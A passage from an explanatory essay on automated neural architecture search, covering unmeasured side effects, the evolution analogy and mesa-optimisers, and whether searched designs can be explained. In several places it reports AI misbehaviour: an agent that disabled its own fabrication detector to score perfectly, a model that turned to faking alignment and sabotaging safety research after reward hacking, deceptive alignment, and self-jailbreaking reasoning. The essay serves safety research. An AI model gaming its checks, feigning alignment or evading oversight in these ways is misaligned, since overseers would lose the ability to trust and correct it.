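ASI-Arch may have selected for higher memory use without being designed to. The judge could consider efficiency, but measured memory was not part of the fitness score. When Xu and colleagues compared the networks at 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists needed between 42% and 99% more memory than DeltaNet. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly, which was still well above the system's minimum of half the baseline's speed.

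Security is a more worrying case because weaknesses don't show up in ordinary use. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers from ten search methods, including random sampling, with seven hand-designed classifiers, all trained in the same way. The searched networks were usually slightly more accurate, but they were easier to attack.

An evasion attack alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, attackers could make the searched networks choose the class they had ranked second in over 90% of attempts, and the class they had ranked last in over 75%. Out of 1,000 pictures, more than 300 could be used to attack seven of the searched networks successfully, while fewer than ten worked against all seven hand-designed networks. This comparison is somewhat unequal because there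 were more than seven searched networks. The searched networks also lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones when 20% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures had random labels.

Pang and colleagues trace this to a shortcut in the search. Most methods judge candidates before their training is complete, which favours networks that learn fast. In such networks the gradients are smooth and reliably indicate how the error will change, which helps an attacker raise the error as much as it helps the learning rule lower it. Before training, gradients varied from picture to picture less than a hundredth as much in the searched networks as in the hand-designed ones. The searched cells also tended to be wide and shallow, with many connections that skip operations.

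The randomly sampled design did not fit the general pattern in two of the tests, which supports the idea that selection contributed to the weakness. Yang and colleagues found that these searches improved accuracy only slightly over random designs. If selection did contribute, the searches may have had a larger effect on a property that nobody was measuring.

### Agreement and dispute

*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) also found that searched networks were weaker against strong evasion attacks. When an attack altered each CIFAR-10 picture in ten small steps, five hand-designed networks still classified between 20% and 26% of the pictures correctly, compared with 3% to 11% for five searched ones. Against a weaker, single-step attack, most of the searched networks did better than the hand-designed ones. On ImageNet, the hand-designed networks did better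 against every attack. These comparisons are less controlled than Pang's because other researchers had trained some of the networks, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

Studies disagree about whether searched networks are worse for privacy than hand-designed ones. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular picture was in a network's training data, which can matter if, for example, the pictures are medical scans. Pang and colleagues found that searched networks were more vulnerable to this attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, generally found the opposite. They tested five versions of the attack, whereas Pang and colleagues tested one, in which the attacker sees only the network's final answer. In one of the five, on CIFAR-10, nine of the ten searched networks resisted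 the attack better than all ten hand-designed ones.

Training may explain part of this result too. Huang and colleagues report each network's test accuracy and how far it falls below the training accuracy. These figures show that five of the searched networks had learned only 66% to 80% of their CIFAR-10 training pictures, while the hand-designed networks had learned practically all of theirs. A network that has memorised less of its training data can leak less of it, whatever its architecture. Huang and colleagues advise testing each searched design individually.

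The evidence that architectures found by search are more vulnerable is fairly good for evasion attacks and unsettled for privacy. All of it comes from small image classifiers. The suggested cause is that searches judge candidates early in training, so a search that trained its candidates for longer might not produce this vulnerability.

### Adding the missing property to the score

Once researchers know about a weakness, they can select against it. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), Jung, Lukasik and Keuper attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in a small search space. Among networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%, so a search has plenty of robust designs to choose from. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search that scores candidates on ordinary and attacked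 pictures together. After training on attacked pictures, its designs were accurate and highly robust.

Fixing one weakness can make another worse. Pang and colleagues gave the DARTS cell more depth and replaced its skip connections. The success rate of evasion attacks fell from 100% to 82% for the second most likely class and from 87% to 66% for the least likely. But the new cell was more vulnerable to corrupted training data. Jung and colleagues degraded pictures in 15 ways, such as adding noise or blur, and found that a design's rank on one kind of damage was a poor guide to its rank on another. Including noise in the score therefore does not ensure that a search will find designs that handle blur well.

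If developers try 50 finalists on a held-out test and keep the best, the test becomes another round of the search, and the winner's score is again too high. Results on new benchmarks also need a comparison with designs that the search did not select. ASI-Arch's five finalists led DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and by 0.29 on six new ones. That drop may reflect the new benchmarks more than any overfitting by ASI-Arch, because Mamba2, which people designed, fell further, from 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet to 0.13 behind.

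Safety is harder to add to a search's evaluation than robustness to blur. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out safety, a self-improving system could become less aligned with human intentions over many generations. They suggest including safety and transparency in the evaluation. Their experiment with fabricated tool use was a first attempt at this, but the agent with the perfect score had disabled the detector.

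## The comparison with evolution producing humans

A search for capable AI could produce a system that pursues something other than what it was selected for. This is a more serious worry than the coding agent that disabled its own fabrication detector, which need not have wanted anything. People who think this outcome likely often cite human evolution as a case where it has already happened. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, and it produced human beings, who pursue food, friendship and knowledge for their own sake and often use contraception.

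In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich discuss a different argument, that AI systems could themselves undergo natural selection and become selfish. In the argument about unchosen aims, evolution is only a precedent, so the argument's strength depends on how closely evolution resembles what developers do.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) drew the comparison in his paper on whether machines can think. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in conversation, and he guessed that it would need no more than a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would have taken fifty years to write it. He therefore suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educating it.

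The first child machine would probably be poor, so an experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to work faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

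Turing also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. So he expected people to use foresight in designing the learner but to know little about what it had learned. Much of the later disagreement is about whether the foresight or the ignorance matters more.

### Two ways to match the parts

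Turing compared evolution with the design of a learning machine. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compared it with the learning itself. In their version, gradient descent corresponds to evolution, because both adjust a system little by little according to a score, and the trained network corresponds to a human being. Steven Byrnes, whose views on design rationale came up earlier, proposed a version closer to Turing's. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome with the code that engineers write, and training with everything a person learns after birth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

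| In human history | Training as evolution (Hubinger and colleagues) | Training as a lifetime (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training, usually by gradient descent | The engineers who write the code, or a program that searches in their place |
| The genome | No close counterpart, because training sets the weights directly | The code for the architecture and the learning rule |
| Learning during one life | Whatever the trained network works out while it runs | Training |
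| An adult human | The trained network | The trained network |

If training is like evolution, developers have been running the risky process ever since they began training networks, and a machine-designed architecture only changes which network they train. Ordinary AI development involves no evolution if training is instead like a lifetime, because people write the equivalent of the genome. Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution".

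Automated search makes Byrnes's version of the comparison more literal, because a program takes the role of evolution. AutoML-Zero, for example, passed on the code of its best learning algorithms but nothing they had learned. Brains evolved in much the same way, since children inherit their parents' genes but not their memories.

Byrnes's version also shows how little a search over architectures can specify directly. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to describe each connection in an adult brain, so most of what a person knows has to come from experience. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and expect that a search over architectures could create one too. The funnel can be extremely narrow. A pair of DARTS cells takes only about 60 bits to specify, because there are roughly $10^{18} \approx 2^{60}$ possible pairs. Sixty bits can influence how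 a network learns, but they are too few to encode a picture of a cat or a list of goals. A learning rule stored in a neural network, such as Disco57, can hold far more information.

### What a mesa-optimiser is

Under either version, the product of a search may or may not have aims. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers do not search either, whereas a chess program that compares the likely results of many moves is an optimiser.

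Gradient descent is itself an optimiser, and it may happen to produce a network that works like the chess program. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the score used in training. The mesa-objective is what the network's own search optimises for, and programmers don't write it.

They name several conditions that would make mesa-optimisers more likely. One is variety in the task, which they illustrate with a simple model. Suppose a task comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs a different strategy. Training has a total optimising power of $P$ bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the possible strategies. It can spend all of this on ready-made habits, which gives each variant $P/N$ bits. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that contributes $x$ bits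 of searching of its own every time it runs. Each variant then gets

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P=1{,}000$ and each bit of internal search takes 40 bits to build, so $f(x)=40x$. With ten variants, habits alone give each variant 100 bits, while a network with $x=20$ gives only $200/10+20=40$. With 1,000 variants, habits alone give 1 bit and the searching network gives 20.2. Under these assumptions, internal search does better than habits alone when there are more than 40 variants. The numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy, but the model explains why they worry more about general-purpose systems than about digit classifiers.

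Pressure to keep a solution short has a similar effect, since a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Mesa-optimisers also become more likely if the network is large enough to represent many different algorithms, can store intermediate results, or has a task that involves predicting people, who are themselves optimisers. Training that changes the network in small steps can only produce a mesa-optimiser if most of those steps improve the score. Narrow tasks, limits on running time and a search procedure that programmers have already built in should all make mesa-optimisers less likely.

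Several of these conditions depend on the architecture, so a search could change them without anyone scoring them. DeltaNet, the design from which ASI-Arch starts, already learns while it runs. Each update to its memory is exactly one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac12\lVert v_t-S_{t-1}k_t\rVert^2$. This learner is harmless, since people built it in and it only stores values accurately. But ASI-Arch's agents can rewrite this part of the network, and the fitness score doesn't measure what kind of learning the new version does.

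### How the aims could differ from the score

Training selects a network by its results, so it can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the training score is the same either way. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, an agent that looks for red things would go to the furniture. The researchers call this agent pseudo-aligned, because its aim agreed with the base objective only on the training examples.

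They also think that training may favour the wrong aim because it is easier to pursue. If evolution had produced people who cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain. Early humans also could not observe their genes, so a desire to spread them would have required a detailed inborn account of what genes are.

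A language model is in a different position because its training text is full of descriptions of what people want. A summary posted in the discussion of Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes this point against the comparison with evolution. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it. Hubinger and colleagues consider the extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the base objective well enough to score highly on it but does so only as a means to some other end.

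They describe evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they don't rest their case on human history. They also say that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

### Evolution as proof that a search can succeed

Some researchers see evolution mainly as a reason to expect success. In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, which would start from something simple and produce general AI by itself. He contrasted this with the usual "manual" approach, in which researchers discover dozens or hundreds of components that someone eventually has to combine. An AI-generating algorithm would search for architectures and learning algorithms, and create the environments in which the systems learn. ASI-Arch belongs to the search for architectures,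 and Disco57 to the search for learning algorithms. Clune thought the environments would be the hardest part, and in 2019 researchers had barely begun work on them.

He argues that such an algorithm can work because one already has. Darwinian evolution produced the human mind, even though it is "remarkably unintelligent". He also points to the history of computer vision, where researchers first wrote the whole system by hand, then wrote only the features and let a program learn how to use them, and finally let it learn everything.

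Evolution is good evidence that a search can produce general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that today's computers could run such a search. Natural evolution used an enormous amount of computation, as Clune acknowledges, and nobody knows how much of it a better-designed search could avoid. Evolution on Earth is also a single case, so it is little evidence of how often such a process succeeds.

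Clune rejects the label "evolutionary approach" because the outer loop could also use gradient descent or another method. He borrows from nature the structure of a slow, wasteful search wrapped around a fast learner. AI-generating algorithms would therefore include systems like Disco57, whose outer loop doesn't use mutation.

He considered this route more dangerous than the manual one. A researcher might combine the right components with enough computing power and find out only afterwards that the process had taken off, though he thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand. He also thought the resulting systems would be less likely to share human values. Some researchers might copy nature's ruthless competition because it seemed the fastest way to succeed, and so produce systems prone to violence and deception. Others might create the same incentives without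 noticing.

The danger to values comes mainly from the environments, which loops such as ASI-Arch do not design. Clune's remaining concern applies directly to architectures. He expects an AI-generating algorithm to produce a very large black box that is harder to understand than a machine people built piece by piece. But he adds that any network capable of general intelligence may be so hard to understand that the extra obscurity makes no difference. People might eventually work out how such a system thinks, but this could take many years, and he considers understanding most important around the time the first very powerful systems appear.

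Clune published the idea anyway. He believes technology does more good than harm, though he acknowledges that this one could be an exception. He also finds it hard to imagine society not exploring the fastest path to general AI.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes argues that AGI is unlikely to come from anything resembling evolution. He counts a process as evolution-like only if a program searches for an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent on its own once the search has stopped. He excludes neural architecture search because it adjusts a few readable settings in code that people wrote. This is a fair description of DARTS, with its seven hand-written operations, but not of ASI-Arch, whose agents write whole programs. Byrnes also imagines engineers having no idea what the result of an evolution-like search is doing, which doesn't fit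 ASI-Arch either, because its programs mostly combine published ideas.

His first argument comes from the history of engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics, and did not breed thousands of random machines. Similarly, people invented every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks learning algorithms suit human designers because they take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles. Automated design, in his view, suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as an image classifier that has to capture all the ways a truck can look.

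Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he knew of no state-of-the-art learning algorithm that a search had designed from scratch. Searches have since produced Lion and Disco57, which weakens the historical pattern. The pattern has not disappeared, because neither search started from scratch; people supplied gradient descent in both cases.

Byrnes also argues that an evolution-like search would take too long. Each trial would have to last until the learner had built an understanding of the world, which he expects to take at least weeks and possibly more than a year. A search limited to a few dozen trials gets only a few dozen bits of information about what works, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent an algorithm. In practice, he says, the programmers would inspect each result, form a hypothesis and run small tests rather than wait for the search.

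Language-model agents work much as Byrnes says the programmers would. ASI-Arch kept its networks so small that a trial took less than six GPU-hours on average, and its agents examined each result before proposing the next design. The agents also start with far more than a few dozen bits of information, because they can draw on the research literature. Evolution had no such knowledge and could not plan ahead. Knowledge and planning make the agents much more efficient than a blind search, but also make their designs less strange. The objection therefore gives some reason to think that the designs won't be alien, but no reason to think that machines can't design architectures.

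Finally, Byrnes expects a learning algorithm that arises inside a trained network to run very slowly. If such a network needs to sort a list, for example, it can learn to do so, but only through matrix multiplications, which take far longer than ordinary sorting code. The programmers can't speed up the sorting because they don't know the network is doing it. He thinks the slowdown could be many orders of magnitude.

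This objection doesn't apply to agents that write code. A compiler can translate their programs into efficient instructions, as it would a person's. ASI-Arch's finalists trained more slowly than DeltaNet, but not by anything close to orders of magnitude. Having the design as code removes the speed penalty and also allows engineers to read it.

Byrnes thinks the comparison might hold in one scenario, where a search produces a system that starts out knowing a great deal about the world and can keep extending that knowledge by itself. He thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had at least part of this. He doubted that training would readily produce the rest, because a system that already knows the answers has less need to learn. Agents that keep a log of their own experiments have since come closer, though Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did not always learn from its log.

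### Pope's objections

Pope argued against a more specific prediction, the sharp left turn, in which AI systems suddenly become capable across many fields and the methods for keeping them aligned with human intentions fail at the same time. People who expect this often cite how quickly human abilities surpassed anything that evolution had built in.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to escaping a bottleneck that AI development doesn't have. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In most animals, nearly everything the brain has learned is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture accumulates knowledge roughly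 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

AI systems would jump in capability for the same reason humans did only if developers gave an inner learner about a billion times as much optimising power as the outer search, left it unsupervised, and kept deleting what it learned. Pope compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps. Its cars would explode, but other carmakers would learn nothing from the explosions. He says real developers get the best results by using most of their computing power for one large training run and little for architecture search.

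ASI-Arch repeats some of evolution's wastefulness, since it trained more than a thousand networks from scratch and then abandoned their weights. But its shared database and library of human papers gave it something like culture from the beginning. There is no great store of lost learning to recover, so Pope's explanation of the human jump gives no reason to expect a similar jump here.

Pope accepts that AI progress could become rapid, possibly because AI systems contribute to AI research. He expects it to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities and easier to study in advance.

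He also argues that human behaviour today is a misleading example of aims that went wrong. Each person's brain learns throughout life in the world that person grows up in, so a modern person who likes ice cream learned what to want in the modern world, not on the savanna. On this view, ancient and modern humans are two training runs of one learning system on different data. Comparing them does not show what happens when a single trained system meets a new situation, which is what worries people about AI. Developers can also penalise behaviour they dislike, as the summary of his earlier post points out, whereas evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed.

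His most important claim for architecture search is that architecture choices seem "values neutral". He thinks a language model gets its values mostly from its training data, so training it with the Lion optimiser instead of the usual one would barely change how nice it is. If he is right, a search could produce a completely unfamiliar architecture without affecting its aims. The conditions that Hubinger and colleagues list suggest otherwise, since an architecture with more memory might make a network more likely to pursue aims in the first place. Neither he nor Hubinger and colleagues tested these predictions.

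### Replies to the objections

Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A commenter on Pope's post asked whether this recreates the two-level structure he had described, since the model does a great deal of unsupervised work within each step of training. Another commenter answered that training can respond to the reasoning as well as the result, while evolution could never respond to an animal's thoughts. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next, so it does not start over as each newborn animal does.

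A further comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes an ability that language models lacked, which is learning more by thinking, without new data. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. If AI systems acquired this ability, their progress might speed up sharply for a reason unrelated to Pope's bottleneck. Pope held to his position, explaining in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that he rejects the human jump as evidence for an AI jump, and also rejects attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

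Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the economist Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they argue that even if you know how evolution or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like sucralose, or that peacocks would like enormous tails. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump or a billionfold difference in computing power, so much of Pope's case doesn't apply to it. But his other point, that developers can see and correct what a system does during training, still applies.

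Yudkowsky and Soares think that this supervision could fail. Conitzer describes a scenario from the book in which an AI comes to think in new concepts, as different from ours as scientific terms are from everyday ones, and safeguards meant to catch bad thoughts no longer detect them. Although this is a story and not evidence, correction does depend on people being able to tell which behaviour or reasoning to penalise. Even when they can, the penalty may fail, as it did with the agent that disabled its detector.

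*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the philosophical objection that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have failed to share them. The comparison withstands this objection if it refers only to the standard by which selection works. But the two cases still differ, because nobody was disappointed when humans turned out not to care about their genes, whereas people define the score for an AI system to get something they want and could lose out if the system pursues another aim.

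Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison. If careful breeders selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect the resulting people to be friendly and correctable across the normal range of human behaviour. He thinks this might not hold at abilities far beyond those of today's humans. Breeding is more like a language-model loop than wild evolution is, because the breeder has a purpose and can look at the animals. But breeders get only what they select for, and ASI-Arch's fitness score doesn't measure friendliness.

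Foresight also creates a danger that neither evolution nor a blind search has. An agent that writes code for a successor could, in principle, shape it to serve the agent's own aims, which natural selection could not do because it has no intentions. As the proposers get better at planning ahead, the process resembles evolution less and its safety depends more on their aims.

### Experiments on unintended aims

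Experiments on language models are more direct evidence about unintended aims than any comparison with animals. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sometimes tried to sabotage research on AI safety. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but the problem persisted when it worked as an agent.

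When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The result fits Pope's view that a model's values come from its training. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the training produced behaviour that the score did not reward. It does not show that the model is a mesa-optimiser. The researchers inferred the model's aims from what it wrote and did, and a model can act out an aim without searching internally for ways to achieve it.

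Conitzer cites another recent failure, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. They found that after extra training on mathematics or programming, some models produced reasoning that justified answering harmful requests. For example, a model's reasoning might treat someone asking how to steal credit card details as a security professional testing a shop's defences. Adding a small number of safety examples to the training prevented this. Here too, ordinary training changed a model's behaviour without changing its architecture.

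Neither experiment compared architectures, so they don't show whether a machine-designed network would be more or less prone to such problems. ASI-Arch could not have tested this either, because its small networks only learned to predict text and never acted as agents. If one of its designs does make unintended aims more likely, developers would probably not see signs of it until they had adopted the design and trained a large model with it.

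## Whether people can explain the designs that search finds

Tests may miss an unintended aim, so people would also like to judge a design by knowing why it works. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) argues that whether they can know this depends on how the design was made. He uses "design" to mean building something from materials the builder understands, as people do with bridges and most software. In search, people only specify a score, and a program tries candidates until one scores well.

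Flint's example is a program that sorts lists of whole numbers in a setting where one wrong answer would cost lives. A neural network trained for the job might pass every test, but the tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and they give no assurance beyond those limits. Before trusting the network, Flint would follow numbers through its layers, note what each piece seemed to do, and try to work out from his notes a sorting method he could check. Someone who writes an ordinary sorting program can explain its method from the start.

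### Construction and factorisation

Flint describes design as a loop with two phases. In construction, the builder puts pieces together and learns what the materials can do. In factorisation, the builder reorganises the result into parts and pairs each with a "helpful story", a description simple enough to keep in mind and accurate enough that people can rely on it without harm or surprises. For example, a programmer who uses a database can think about rows and tables and ignore where the bits are stored. Too much construction produces a tangled design, while factorising too early produces tidy parts that don't fit the problem.

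A car is comprehensible in this sense because its engine, wheels and transmission each have such an explanation, and so do the parts of the engine. Only a limited amount of extra machinery joins the parts at each level. American regulators rely on this structure when they approve a new aircraft, reviewing the manufacturer's explanation of each subsystem as well as the test results.

Flint argues that search builds programs without factoring them into separate parts. Most programs that do a given job are tangled, and a search that rewards only the score does not favour the few that are tidy. Even if the search started from a tidy program, most small changes would make that program less tidy.

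His argument is mainly about training. Architecture search is a milder case because it often assembles parts that people wrote and can already explain, though they may not have an explanation for the combination.

### Explanations that come afterwards

People can also look for an explanation after the search ends. One objection is that such an explanation, even if it fits, is not the reason the design works. An engineer uses a theory of loads to choose the beams of a bridge, so the bridge stands partly because the theory is right. A search selects a network because it scored well, without using any explanation of how it works. Several explanations may fit the same results but imply different behavior in a new situation. Searching for a design and an explanation together doesn't solve this, because the search would need a way to tell a true explanation from a plausible one.

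*Search versus design* describes a medical example in which Wu and colleagues trained diagnostic networks so that a decision tree, which people can read, would give nearly the same answers. On one task, the tree and the network agreed in 85% to 90% of cases. Flint was disappointed because the tree imitates the network's answers without showing how the network reaches them. The tree doesn't help in the remaining cases, where a doctor would most want to know what the network was doing.

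Evolution offers some reason to be more hopeful. It doesn't select for designs that people can understand, yet an animal's body has parts that make sense. Food passes through a tube with organs along it, bones hold the body up, and muscles pull on tendons. Separate parts may even help a search, since a change to one is less likely to break the others. Flint suggests that the genome's limited capacity pushed evolution somewhat in this direction. But he still counts trees and human bodies as incomprehensible in his sense, because people have studied them for centuries and still don't fully understand them.

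Both points are right, but they apply at different levels. A person can learn in a minute what the stomach does, but doctors still often have to try a drug to find out whether it works. An engineer can follow a new phone's circuits largely because they resemble those of older phones and come with documentation. A machine-made design could have neat parts but no documentation and little resemblance to earlier designs.

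### A circuit that depended on its own silicon

The best-known example of a design that was found by search and proved hard to explain is a circuit by Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex. His 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an evolutionary search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had to fit into 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, each of which performs a simple logical operation and passes the result to its neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits determined what the cells did and how they were connected. The program loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it both tones and measured how much the output differed between them. The search ran for about 5,000 generations, with 50 candidates in each.

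An engineer would normally compare the tone with a clock. Thompson supplied no clock, and each cell reacts within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast to time these tones directly. The evolved circuit still told them apart. Only about a third of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. It also performed worse when he loaded the same bits onto another part of the chip. The circuit relied on physical properties that chip designers expect users to ignore, and it was tuned to those of one patch of silicon.

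In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), Thompson and Paul Layzell worked out how the circuit's feedback loops turn a small effect into a clean output. They ruled out several explanations of how the circuit measured time, including the chip heating itself, but did not identify the physical effect responsible. People therefore had the whole specification and understood most of the workings, but lacked a full rationale because they could not explain the step on which everything else depended.

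The specification did not even determine how the circuit would behave, since the same bits gave different results elsewhere on the chip. Neural networks are easier in this respect because engineers design digital chips so that the same code gives the same results, apart from small rounding differences. A search over code can't normally exploit the physical properties of the chip it runs on.

### Cells with a simple explanation

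The image cells from the early architecture searches were much easier to explain. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, drew the wiring of five well-known cells without the operations. They defined a cell's depth as the number of connections on its longest path from input to output, and its width as the number of internal nodes connected directly to the cell's inputs. A node counts as half if only one of its two connections comes from those inputs. In the DARTS cell, three of the four nodes take both connections from the inputs and the fourth takes one, so the width is 3.5 out of a possible 4. The depth is 3, where the minimum is 2. Most of the searched cells were close to the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed.

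Shu and colleagues suspected that judging candidates early in training favours cells that learn fast, a shortcut that Pang and colleagues later blamed for security weaknesses. To test this, Shu's group rewired the cells at random and trained the variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original DARTS cell learned fastest and most steadily, and its variants learned more slowly the deeper and narrower they were. Swapping the operations at random while keeping the wiring barely changed the speed.

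A known result about gradient descent helps to explain the difference. For $N$ steps of constant size $\eta$, it limits how steep the loss $f$ can still be, on average, at a randomly chosen point of the training:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(f_{start}-f_{min})}{N\eta}+K s^2\eta$$

$K$ measures how abruptly the gradient can change from place to place, and $s^2$ measures how much it varies between batches of data. The result holds only for steps smaller than $1/K$. Wide, shallow cells had smoother losses and less variable gradients, so the second term is smaller for them. That term also grows with the step size, which fits Shu and colleagues' observation that the cells differed little with small steps, but one of the deep, narrow variants failed to learn at all with steps 100 times larger.

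This explains why the searches selected the wide, shallow cells, but it doesn't show that the cells are worth using. Shu and colleagues found that these cells did not necessarily do better on new pictures than other cells from the same search space. The explanation for the DARTS wiring is that it suited the search's shortcut.

Knowing this, researchers could check for it in later methods. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) reports a modified DARTS whose best cell had a width of 3 and a depth of 4. It also reports that in two of four test spaces, every operation in the cell chosen by the original DARTS had no weights. An engineer can see at once from such a specification that something is wrong, because the cell has nothing to learn. The strongest version of the new method reduced the share of operations without weights to one in eight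 in both spaces.

Wan and Ru (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, analysed cells from many different searches to learn which parts matter. They found that large parts of the cells could change with hardly any effect on accuracy. Searching for a separate reduction cell also made very little difference, although that cell accounts for half of the roughly 60 bits that specify a DARTS pair of cells. The parts that did matter followed similar, simple patterns. When Wan and Ru required those patterns and chose everything else at random, the resulting networks matched or beat the best searched ones. They doubt that anyone can find truly novel architectures in spaces like these.

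That last experiment is better evidence than a description of the winning designs, because it used the explanation to build new designs that work. People ended up with the full specification of these cells and most of the rationale for them. Neither group set out to explain how the trained networks worked.

The result also agrees with an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which Flint discusses. Finite data can't single out one best model, so many models will usually be almost equally good, and some of them are likely to be easy to understand. Rudin was writing about trained models, but the DARTS space is a clear example among architectures, since a developer could choose the simplest good cell and lose almost no performance.

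### Radio chips with unfamiliar shapes

Some searches outside machine learning produce useful designs that nobody can explain in this way. In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published one such search, for the metal structures that steer high-frequency signals around a radio chip. Engineers usually assemble these from standard shapes whose behaviour they know. The group's program instead divides a flat area into small squares, each of which can be filled with metal or left empty. A neural network trained on simulations predicts how each pattern will affect the signals, far faster than a simulation could, and a search uses the predictions to find a pattern with the required behaviour.

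The resulting shapes look random. Sengupta told Princeton's news service that people can't really understand them, though the shapes can work better than conventional ones. He also said the program makes mistakes that human designers still have to correct.

Here people have the specification, a picture of the metal, but no rationale beyond the fact that the pattern works. The finished structure contains no trained weights, so there is nothing learned in it to interpret. The lack of a rationale does little harm because the physics is known. An engineer who distrusts the neural network can run a full electromagnetic simulation of the pattern, then make the chip and measure it across the frequencies it has to handle. Flint accepts that tests alone may be enough for simple things. But nobody has equations that predict what a language model will do, or a complete list of the situations it will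 meet.

### The form of ASI-Arch's designs

The architectures from ASI-Arch are at the legible end of the range. PathGateFusionNet, the winner of the final test in 2025, keeps DeltaNet's memory and puts three other routes beside it. For each token, it does the following:

1. It prepares four candidate outputs. One is a direct copy, one draws on nearby tokens, one draws on a longer stretch of text, and one is what DeltaNet's memory returns.
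2. A first gate, which is a small learned calculation, divides the output between the copy and the other three together.
3. A second gate divides the second share among those three.
4. The network adds up the candidates in these proportions. A small extra connection always stays open, so that training can still reach the layer if a gate nearly closes. Each attention head then has a gate of its own that adjusts the output.

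If $g$ is the share that goes to the copy, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ add up to 1, the main part is

$$o=g\,o_{copy}+(1-g)\,(a_1 o_{near}+a_2 o_{far}+a_3 o_{memory})$$

With $g=0.2$ and $a=(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$, for example, the memory supplies 40% of the output and each of the other routes 20%.

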